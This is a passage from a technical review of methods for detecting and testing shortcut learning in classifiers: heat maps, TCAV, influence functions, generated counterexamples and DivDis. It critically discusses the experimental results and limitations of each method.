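Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age classes, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for instance, only those of children before puberty had the tag, so the training data contained no counterexamples.

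To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class, $x'$ the image with the cue added and $j$ the class linked to the cue, the spurious score is

$$P\left(\hat{y}(x') = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \neq j\right)$$

If adding the tag turns 90 of 100 such predictions into "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. Their results therefore concern models that depend on a cue almost completely or hardly at all. A fine-tuned model that uses both the bird and the background could score between these thresholds.

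The team then compared heat maps with a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

- The known-cue measure compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The unknown-cue measure, which they call "cause for concern", compares the maps of the spurious and normal models on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
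- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two models on images with the cue. A high value is again bad, because the normal model then appears to use the cue too.

These are the results for the plain gradient:

| Comparison | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
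| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The heat maps marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, and the team reports similar findings for the stripe. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best (0.76 to 0.88) but also had the highest false-alarm values (0.68 to 0.73). All four methods did badly on the blur, but how badly is uncertain, because another table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur in hand X-rays, under a label that seems to describe the same comparison.

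The false alarms are a serious problem. The team also measured how closely the normal model's map resembled the ideal map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, with the plain gradient, the normal model scored 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model relied on it.

### Why an unknown cue is harder

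A heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. If the corner of an X-ray is as black as the baseline, the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ in the integrated gradients formula is zero there, so every pixel in the corner scores zero, however strongly the model would react to a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Their results support this best for guided backpropagation, where the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 on images without the tag. The maps differed more for the other three methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But two normal models trained from different starting weights may also produce different maps, and a difference that doesn't point to the corner of the image gives the engineer little to investigate.

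TCAV had the same difficulty. For the hand X-rays, the team tested the planted cues along with parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the team tested for them, but not the blur. When the team compared the spurious and normal models on the anatomical concepts alone, a statistical test showed no difference. TCAV did, however, raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

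Training-point ranking could even make a faulty model look better. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training examples had the cue when the model relied on it than when it didn't. Because the cue occurred in only one class, more of these examples also came from the right class, which people normally take as a sign of a good model.

The unknown-cue measure assumes that the user has only images without the cue. This is true of a hospital that receives a model trained elsewhere, but not of someone who has only the original data. When the correlation is complete, every waterbird photograph contains water, so the heat maps can mark it. The user then has to decide whether the marked water means the model relies on it, and the false-alarm results show how unreliable that judgement can be. The top-ranked training examples don't help either, since every waterbird among them is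 on water whichever feature the model uses.

### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw a model's predictions, with or without one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

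| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating below the neutral 3, and only when participants had been told about possible cues. The team concludes that none of the methods was effective for people who hadn't been told.

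The explanations may still have had some effect. Uninformed participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types, and the team marks all three reductions as statistically significant. But the lower ratings don't show that participants found the cue, and influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much. One-point differences also need caution, because informed participants without explanations rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

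Most other user studies make the task easier by naming the cue. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), 125 participants judged whether a black border around an image had affected a prediction. They did best with the study's own method, but they knew to look for the border. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people examined example images of abstract animals arranged by a classifier's output. Only 43% identified a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias, although 83% correctly confirmed that the model used the position of the arms, the feature it was meant to use. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used the same kind of images to test whether explanations work better than looking at inputs and outputs alone. In its first study, 50 participants struggled to find both biases by inspection alone.

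*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measured how well people could predict a classifier's answers on new images after seeing a few explained examples. They predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. They also criticised Adebayo and colleagues' measures as hard to interpret. When they replaced heat maps with pure noise, the unknown-cue measure was 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for ideal heat maps.

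They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues for two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. The columns headed "hardest" cover images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it.

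| Explanation | dSprites, all | dSprites, hardest | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Training examples | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

All the scores are above chance. On 3dshapes, heat maps identified the faulty models almost perfectly even from the hardest images, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the fault.

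This shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but it falls well short of detecting an unknown one. The second network learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the same cue it was later tested on. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection, and anyone who could build it would already know the cue. The network might also be detecting a side effect of training on altered images. In a simpler test with ideal heat maps, which show only what a model relies on, the score on the hardest images was 49%. The real maps therefore contain some other difference, which may not help anyone name the shortcut.

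### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that attribution can locate a planted cue when the input contains it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) trained an emotion classifier on speech with added coughs and located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. The paper claims that the explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But the test recordings contained the coughs. In the paper's example, the model trained on clean speech also gave the cough some importance, a mild form of the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found.

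*Learn to Rank* (2026) planted a white circle in every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned an image network for one epoch. Its explanation tool had learned from the network before fine-tuning, and at first it marked ordinary features of the class. It marked the circle only after being adjusted to the fine-tuned network for up to five rounds. A tool built for the original model can therefore miss what fine-tuning added.

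*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines heat maps with training-point ranking to mark the relevant part of an influential training image. As a planted patch became more common in the training data, more of the marked pixels fell inside it. The test used ship images with the same patch added, so creating them required knowing about the patch.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also tested influence functions more closely on language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without, for example, the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction. They then checked whether the examples ranked as influential for that construction contained it. On average the examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the removed property. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score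 may come from another feature that occurs alongside the property, which is the same problem as with ducks and lakes. They also cite evidence that influence functions can miss the effects of whole groups of examples. Removing one of a thousand lake photographs would hardly change a classifier, even if it had learned the shortcut from them all together.

A more promising idea is to watch for a decline in the importance an explanation gives to the concepts that should matter. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the relevant images, in eleven steps. The importance its method gave to real concepts tracked the models' reliance on them, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. Such a decline could warn a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is. But the experiment compared eleven models, and someone with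 a single model wouldn't know how much importance to expect. An alternative method based on a concept bottleneck had a correlation of −0.84 on CelebA, so it tended to give real concepts more importance when the models relied on them less.

### Methods that propose their own candidates

Adebayo and colleagues object to TCAV mainly because the user must decide which concepts to test. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to BEE, which takes its candidates from captions, or to SHIFT, which takes them from the model's own features. With these methods, the user only has to recognise the cue in a list, which is much easier than thinking of it, but the list still has to contain the cue.

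Adebayo and colleagues examined this limitation in ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts for TCAV. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and didn't work for the stripe or the blur. SpRAy clusters heat maps to find candidate shortcuts. Each cluster may represent a different way of reaching a decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small minority groups. With no minority group, the maps for a class might form a single cluster, leaving the user with nothing to compare it to.

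Some newer methods need varied data for a similar reason. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for cues in image search. They caption a collection of images, take the $k$ images that a model ranks highest for a query, and compute for each item $e$ in the captions

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

where $p$ is the share of images whose captions mention the item. With the query "good" on a collection of faces, smiling faces were overrepresented at the top. The method needs no labels or errors, and Parent and colleagues prove that a biased captioning model doesn't reverse the expected sign of the difference, as long as it detects each item better than chance. But if every waterbird in the collection is on water, both shares are equal and the difference is zero.

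*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) lists spurious concepts without human inspection. It finds concepts that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased setting. Data from such a setting would have to include counterexamples.

Few of these methods have been tested with people who didn't already know the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues tested BEE's concepts with prompts, penalties and generated images, and the people who judged SHIFT's features knew that the cue was gender. *DEXTER* (2025), which explains classifiers with generated images and text, recruited 100 participants, but they rated how well the explanations matched the regions the classifier attended to and didn't have to find a hidden cue.

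*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) came closer to a realistic audit. Five PhD students spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier through its autoencoder features, which the tool could rank by their relation to the model's predictions and errors. The students found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and the short text extracts didn't always show whether the model or the label was wrong. The session was open-ended, so it doesn't show how often people would find a particular shortcut.

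*AuditBench* (2026) is the closest thing to a large blinded test, but it uses an AI agent as the investigator instead of people. The agent tries to discover hidden behaviours in 56 language models using different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't make the agent more successful. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write many varied prompts. The hidden behaviours are not classification shortcuts, so the ranking of tools may not be the same for shortcuts. The results still suggest that a readable list of internal features should be judged by whether it helps an uninformed investigator find the problem, and that trying new inputs is a strong alternative.

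## Obtaining the missing counterexamples

A suspicious word on a list becomes good evidence of a shortcut when changing the input changes the prediction. To test whether a classifier mistakes firefighters for fire trucks, for example, a tester needs pictures of firefighters without a fire truck. If the dataset has none, a tester who already suspects the cue can make them. The tester can also search other data, but this works only if that data contains such pictures.

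### Peafowl with firefighters

Păduraru and colleagues made such pictures to test three of the cues that BEE found in a CLIP probe trained on ImageNet. They used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, to generate 1,000 images from each of two prompts, one for an animal by itself and one for the same animal with the suspected cue. They then checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. BEE's scores also predicted which wrong class the cue should produce, so the test could fail either because the cue had no effect or because it produced a different wrong class.

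| Picture | Correct class | Predicted wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | fire truck, 0.0% |
| Peafowl with firefighters | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | crossword, 0.0% |
| The same dog in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | American lobster, 0.0% |
| The same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

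The peafowl result is the clearest because almost all the errors were "fire truck", which BEE had predicted out of 1,000 possible classes. If the probe had failed only because the generated pictures were unusual, its errors would probably have been more varied.

The two dog results are harder to interpret. The probe misclassified 89.4% of the pictures with shrimp and pasta, but classified only 37.2% of them as lobsters. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, a pasta dish, so some of the other errors may be correct labels for food in the picture. The hairless dog was a poor starting point because the probe recognised fewer than half of these dogs even when no cue was added. For both dogs, the rise in how often the probe chose the expected wrong class is better evidence of the shortcut than the fall in accuracy, because a busier picture can also lower accuracy by causing other kinds of confusion.

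### Artefacts and missing controls

Generated images can contain artefacts that people overlook but that affect a classifier. The probe's high accuracy on images of only a peafowl or only a Bernese mountain dog is somewhat reassuring. The team also repeated the peafowl test with ChatGPT-4o, generating 20 pictures of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. The probe classified all 20 pictures of a peafowl alone correctly, but it labelled 10 of the 20 with a firefighter "fire truck".

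This confirms the shortcut with a different generator, but suggests that its strength depends on the images. The accuracy was 50% on only 20 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%, which is still well above the 5.3% measured with FLUX. The team reports the same pattern in real photographs from a Google News search, but doesn't say how many photographs it used.

A more useful control would have been a peafowl with some other group of people, such as gardeners, because adding firefighters also makes the bird smaller, hides parts of it and changes the setting. If gardeners lowered accuracy nearly as much, the uniforms would explain little of the loss, although they could still explain why the wrong answer was "fire truck".

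Results from other networks show that the prompts changed other things in the pictures besides the cue. One version of RegNetX-3.2GF, an image network trained on ImageNet, recognised 62.1% of the Bernese mountain dogs pictured alone and 69.4% of those pictured near shrimp and pasta. The food is unlikely to have helped, so the second set of pictures was probably easier for this network for some other reason.

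### The same pictures in other networks

The table shows some of the other classifiers that Păduraru and colleagues tested on the peafowl and Bernese mountain dog pictures, including three networks with both older and newer weights. Every network in the table correctly classified every peafowl picture without firefighters.

| Network | Peafowl with firefighters | Bernese mountain dog alone | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
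|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet50, older weights | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet50, newer weights | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1, older weights | 42.6% | 88.1% | 67.1% |
| EfficientNet-B1, newer weights | 84.2% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| RegNetX-32GF, older weights | 66.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| RegNetX-32GF, newer weights | 97.4% | 99.6% | 83.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |

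AlexNet fails to recognise almost all the peafowl with firefighters, while EfficientNetV2-S is barely affected. In each of 19 networks with both older and newer weights, the newer weights recognised more of these peafowl. Each pair shares an architecture and a dataset, so the improvement presumably comes from the training procedure. The newer training did not remove every shortcut, and in EfficientNet-B1 the loss from shrimp and pasta grew from 21.0 to 30.4 points.

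The results in the paper's main text look worse than those in its appendix. The main text lists ten networks, using the older weights for all three that appear twice above, and none recognises more than 81.5% of the peafowl with firefighters. The abstract's claim that some concepts cut ImageNet accuracy "by up to 95%" refers to one class in pictures generated to contain the cue. Accuracy over ImageNet as a whole would hardly change.

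### How often the cue matters

A tester needs to know how often the cue will appear without the class in use to estimate the practical harm. If a share $q$ of peafowl photographs contains firefighters, the shortcut lowers accuracy on peafowl by about $94.7q$ percentage points. If one photograph in 10,000 does, the loss is less than 0.01 points. But a system that looks for fire trucks at the scene of an accident would often be given images of firefighters with no truck in view, and the same shortcut could cause frequent false alarms. Păduraru and colleagues don't estimate these frequencies.

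They also don't say how they chose the three pairs from BEE's long ImageNet lists. The three successes show that the lists contain real shortcuts, but they don't show what share of the listed concepts would pass the same test. Repeating the test with generated pictures for a random sample of the concepts would give an estimate.

BEE's scores could also help to decide which new training examples to collect. BEE ranks the concepts that count against a class as well as those that favour it. The team suggests adding examples that combine a class with concepts that count against it, such as waterbirds in forests, but did not test this.

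### Adding a phrase to medical notes

Text is easier to edit than pictures. Păduraru and colleagues trained a probe on notes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray records, to separate patients with a medical finding from those labelled "no finding". BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to "no finding". The team's explanation is that notes about ill patients name the illness, whereas notes about healthy patients often say the examination showed nothing wrong.

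They then added the phrase "chest examination" to every note, which doesn't change any diagnosis. Recall, the share of a class that the classifier correctly identifies, rose by 2.1% for "no finding" and fell by 2.2% for "finding". If these are percentage points, the classifier would miss about 22 more of every 1,000 patients with a finding.

This comparison is cleaner than the one with peafowl because it uses the same notes before and after the change. But it also lacks a control. Adding any phrase typical of routine notes, or even a meaningless one, might move some borderline cases towards "no finding". The effect is far smaller than the firefighter effect, although BEE had flagged both cues. We can therefore infer little about how much damage a cue does from its place on the list.

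The team also wrote a sentence saying that both the chest examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding". The classifier might have made this mistake even without the two phrases, because the sentence names no particular disease and the training notes usually do.

### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Generating a peafowl with firefighters requires someone to suspect firefighters first. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, instead use the classifier's own gradient to decide what to change. Their method needs an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a vector $z$ and can draw an image $D(z)$ from any such vector. For a classifier $f_b$, the edited vector is

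$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda \frac{\partial f_b(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

Increasing $\lambda$ removes more of whatever supports the classifier's answer. The method stops when the classifier's score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The autoencoder generates the edited image, so the result should be a plausible picture instead of the original with invisible noise added.

A person can compare the two pictures, but the method also measures the change with other classifiers. If $f_1$ recognises a possible cue, its relative change is

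$$\frac{f_1(D(z_\lambda)) - f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z_\lambda)) - f_b(D(z))}$$

Suppose an edit lowers a "smiling" score from 0.9 to 0.3 and an "arched eyebrows" score from 0.8 to 0.5. The relative change is $-0.3/-0.6 = 0.5$, so removing the evidence for a smile also removed some of the evidence for arched eyebrows.

Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for 40 facial attributes in CelebA. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, but their relative change was high. This supports the earlier evidence that correlations in a dataset do not reliably show what a model has learned.

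The team tested whether the method detects a known bias by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the "smiling" score. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows changed in the edited picture. This is an easy test because the biased classifier contains the same eyebrow classifier that is used to measure the bias.

A high relative change is as ambiguous as a correlation between weights, since the "pointy nose" classifier may use the eyebrows or the "arched eyebrows" classifier may use the nose. The 40 classifiers differ only in their last layer, so they are particularly likely to share features. Looking at the edited picture can help to tell which classifier uses the other's feature, if the difference is visible.

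Under complete correlation, a water classifier would again need training pictures from elsewhere, and the autoencoder probably would too. If it had seen ducks only on lakes, it might not be able to remove the lake without removing the duck. Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on two large collections of faces, which contain most combinations of facial attributes.

### Training two classifiers to differ

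Unlabelled data offer a way to find counterexamples without naming a cue. A hospital whose labelled scans all come from treated patients may have many unlabelled scans from untreated ones. Lee and colleagues use such data in DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". It trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads. Every head has to predict the known labels correctly, but training also pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled data. For two heads, the quantity to minimise is their mutual information:

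$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$, while $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. In practice, DivDis uses the predicted probabilities instead of definite answers. Consider four unlabelled images:

| Image | Bird head | Background head | Reversed background head |
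|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Duck in a wood | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Robin in a wood | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| Robin on a lake | landbird | waterbird | landbird |

The bird head and the background head produce each of the four possible pairs of answers once, so every $p(a,b)$ is $1/4$. Each head predicts each class half the time, so $p(a)\,p(b)$ is also $1/4$. Every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information.

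If both heads followed the background, only two pairs of answers would occur, each with probability $1/2$. The mutual information would be

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1/2}{1/4} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

The background head and its reversal also have a mutual information of 0.69, even though they disagree on every image. DivDis does not simply reward disagreement, because two heads that always give opposite answers still rely on the same feature.

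A head could also reduce the first penalty to zero by classifying every unlabelled image as a waterbird. An optional second penalty prevents this by keeping the share of images each head classifies as waterbirds close to an expected value, such as the share of waterbirds in the labelled data.

The example also shows why the unlabelled data must contain counterexamples. If the data contained only ducks on lakes and robins in woods, two heads that classified all of them correctly would give the same answers. Their mutual information would stay at 0.69 even if one head used the bird and the other used the background.

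### Choosing a head with a few labels

To find the head that follows the intended rule, DivDis then ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. A duck in a wood would rank near the top, and its label would favour the bird head. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, but one was enough in the digit-and-vehicle test.

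Randomly chosen images work too, but less efficiently, because the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that, for $N$ heads, the number of random labels needed to choose the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 36 labels.

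A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at heat maps of what each head uses. In the digit-and-vehicle test, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Comparing two maps may be easier than judging one, because the difference between them draws attention to the cue. But heat maps can be misleading, and training the two heads already required suitable unlabelled data.

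DivDis worked well on most of the benchmarks with their minority groups removed. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Label and spurious feature | Standard training | GroupDRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
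| Heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences, negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis because the other two methods used neither the unlabelled images nor the extra labels. On Waterbirds, however, an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, and using the extra labels to choose between its members raised this only to 36.0%. The large gain therefore came from training the heads to differ. DivDis with four labelled images also outperformed two methods that used 128 for further training.

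Wavy hair is the exception, where DivDis did slightly worse than standard training. Training the heads to make different predictions can evidently make the better one less accurate when the standard model relies little on the shortcut.

In a more realistic test, on the chest X-rays, DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also sampled the unlabelled scans so that half showed a drain, which required knowing which scans had one.

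### Why the mix of unlabelled data matters

The Waterbirds result also depends on favourable unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues used the 1,199 standard validation images, which have balanced backgrounds, so about 600 of them were unlabelled counterexamples.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much this matters. They describe the unlabelled data by the share $r$ of examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label. For a bird head and a background head, with equal numbers of both birds and the same $r$ for each, the mutual information is

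$$I = \log 2 + r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

The mutual information between the two heads' answers is zero when $r$ is 0.5, as in the four-image example. It is 0.49 when $r$ is 0.95, the share of Waterbirds training images in which the background matches the bird. DivDis would then penalise the pair of heads it is meant to find. To make its answers independent of the first head's, the second head would have to disagree on about half the images, but only 5% are counterexamples. It would need to use some other feature or change its answers on ordinary images.

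More counterexamples are not always better. When $r$ is zero, every unlabelled image is a counterexample, so the bird head and the background head always disagree and the mutual information is again 0.69. Benoit and colleagues show the effect in the toy task where each example is a point in the plane. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other finds the correct vertical line when the unlabelled data are balanced, but when they are all counterexamples it finds the diagonal, which mixes the correct feature with the spurious one.

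They also tested D-BAT, a related method that directly rewards disagreement. It finds the correct line when the unlabelled data contain only counterexamples, but when those data are balanced, it learns the reverse of the spurious rule and misclassifies the training points. On the digit-and-vehicle images, the accuracy of both methods fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix differed from the one that worked best for each, and it approached chance as $r$ approached 1.

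A developer who doesn't know the cue can't measure $r$. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of penalty according to an estimate of $r$, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix, but both require some idea of what the cue is.

### Pretrained networks and extra heads

The choice of pretrained network matters about as much as the unlabelled data. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4% with the second-best network Benoit and colleagues tried. Across their datasets, the best network beat the second-best by 10 to 20 points. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which network would work best, since the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy performed poorly with both methods.

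These figures assume that someone always picks the best head, so better labelling would not raise them. Adding heads didn't help either. DivDis scored 48.4% with five heads instead of two, and its performance fell further with 64.

Heads that differ from one another can still all miss the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ unlabelled examples and two classes, there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers such that any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. The network must already tend towards useful features, such as the shapes of birds, for one of the heads to find the intended rule.

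The best network can depend on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images. A simple fully connected network reached 89.2% with one unlabelled set and 55.4% with the other, while ResNet18, a small image network, reached 56.7% and 77.0%. A developer therefore can't safely reuse a combination that worked on another dataset.

More recent work tries to avoid the need for special data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) uses the way weight matrices change during training to encourage networks to learn more varied features. The thesis reports overcoming spurious correlations "in simple settings" without the usual assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. Success in larger models is less clear, as Yunis tried several ways of making an ensemble of language models more diverse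 and found no significant improvement over models that differed only by chance.

### Comparing the costs

Making counterexamples requires a hypothesis, a generator that can draw the unusual combination, and someone to check the results. BEE can supply hypotheses fairly quickly. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, and training a probe took about two minutes. Checking 1,000 pictures for every prompt probably takes more work, although a few dozen are enough to reveal a strong effect. A generator is less useful for specialised images such as X-rays, because a radiologist would have to check them and a small artefact could matter.

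DivDis does not examine the model under test. It trains new heads, and a shortcut in one of them may not be present in the developer's existing model. The developer could, however, run the existing model on the images where the heads disagree. Once a person has labelled these images, they can be used as ordinary test examples, and a high error rate on images of ducks in woods would expose the shortcut in that model.

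DivDis needs no hypothesis and very few labels, but its unlabelled data must contain enough of the rare combinations. If one duck photograph in 1,000 shows a wood, a random collection of 1,200 would contain about one counterexample, and collecting 600 counterexamples would take about 600,000 photographs. The larger collection would have the same unfavourable mix, with $r$ close to 1. A developer could improve the mix by searching the collection for ducks in woods, but would first need to suspect the background, as when generating the pictures.

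Unlabelled data are therefore most useful when the model's future inputs already differ from its training data. For example, the hospital whose labelled scans include only treated patients receives untreated patients every day. It wouldn't need to know that drains were the problem, and a radiologist would have to label only the few scans on which the heads disagree most.
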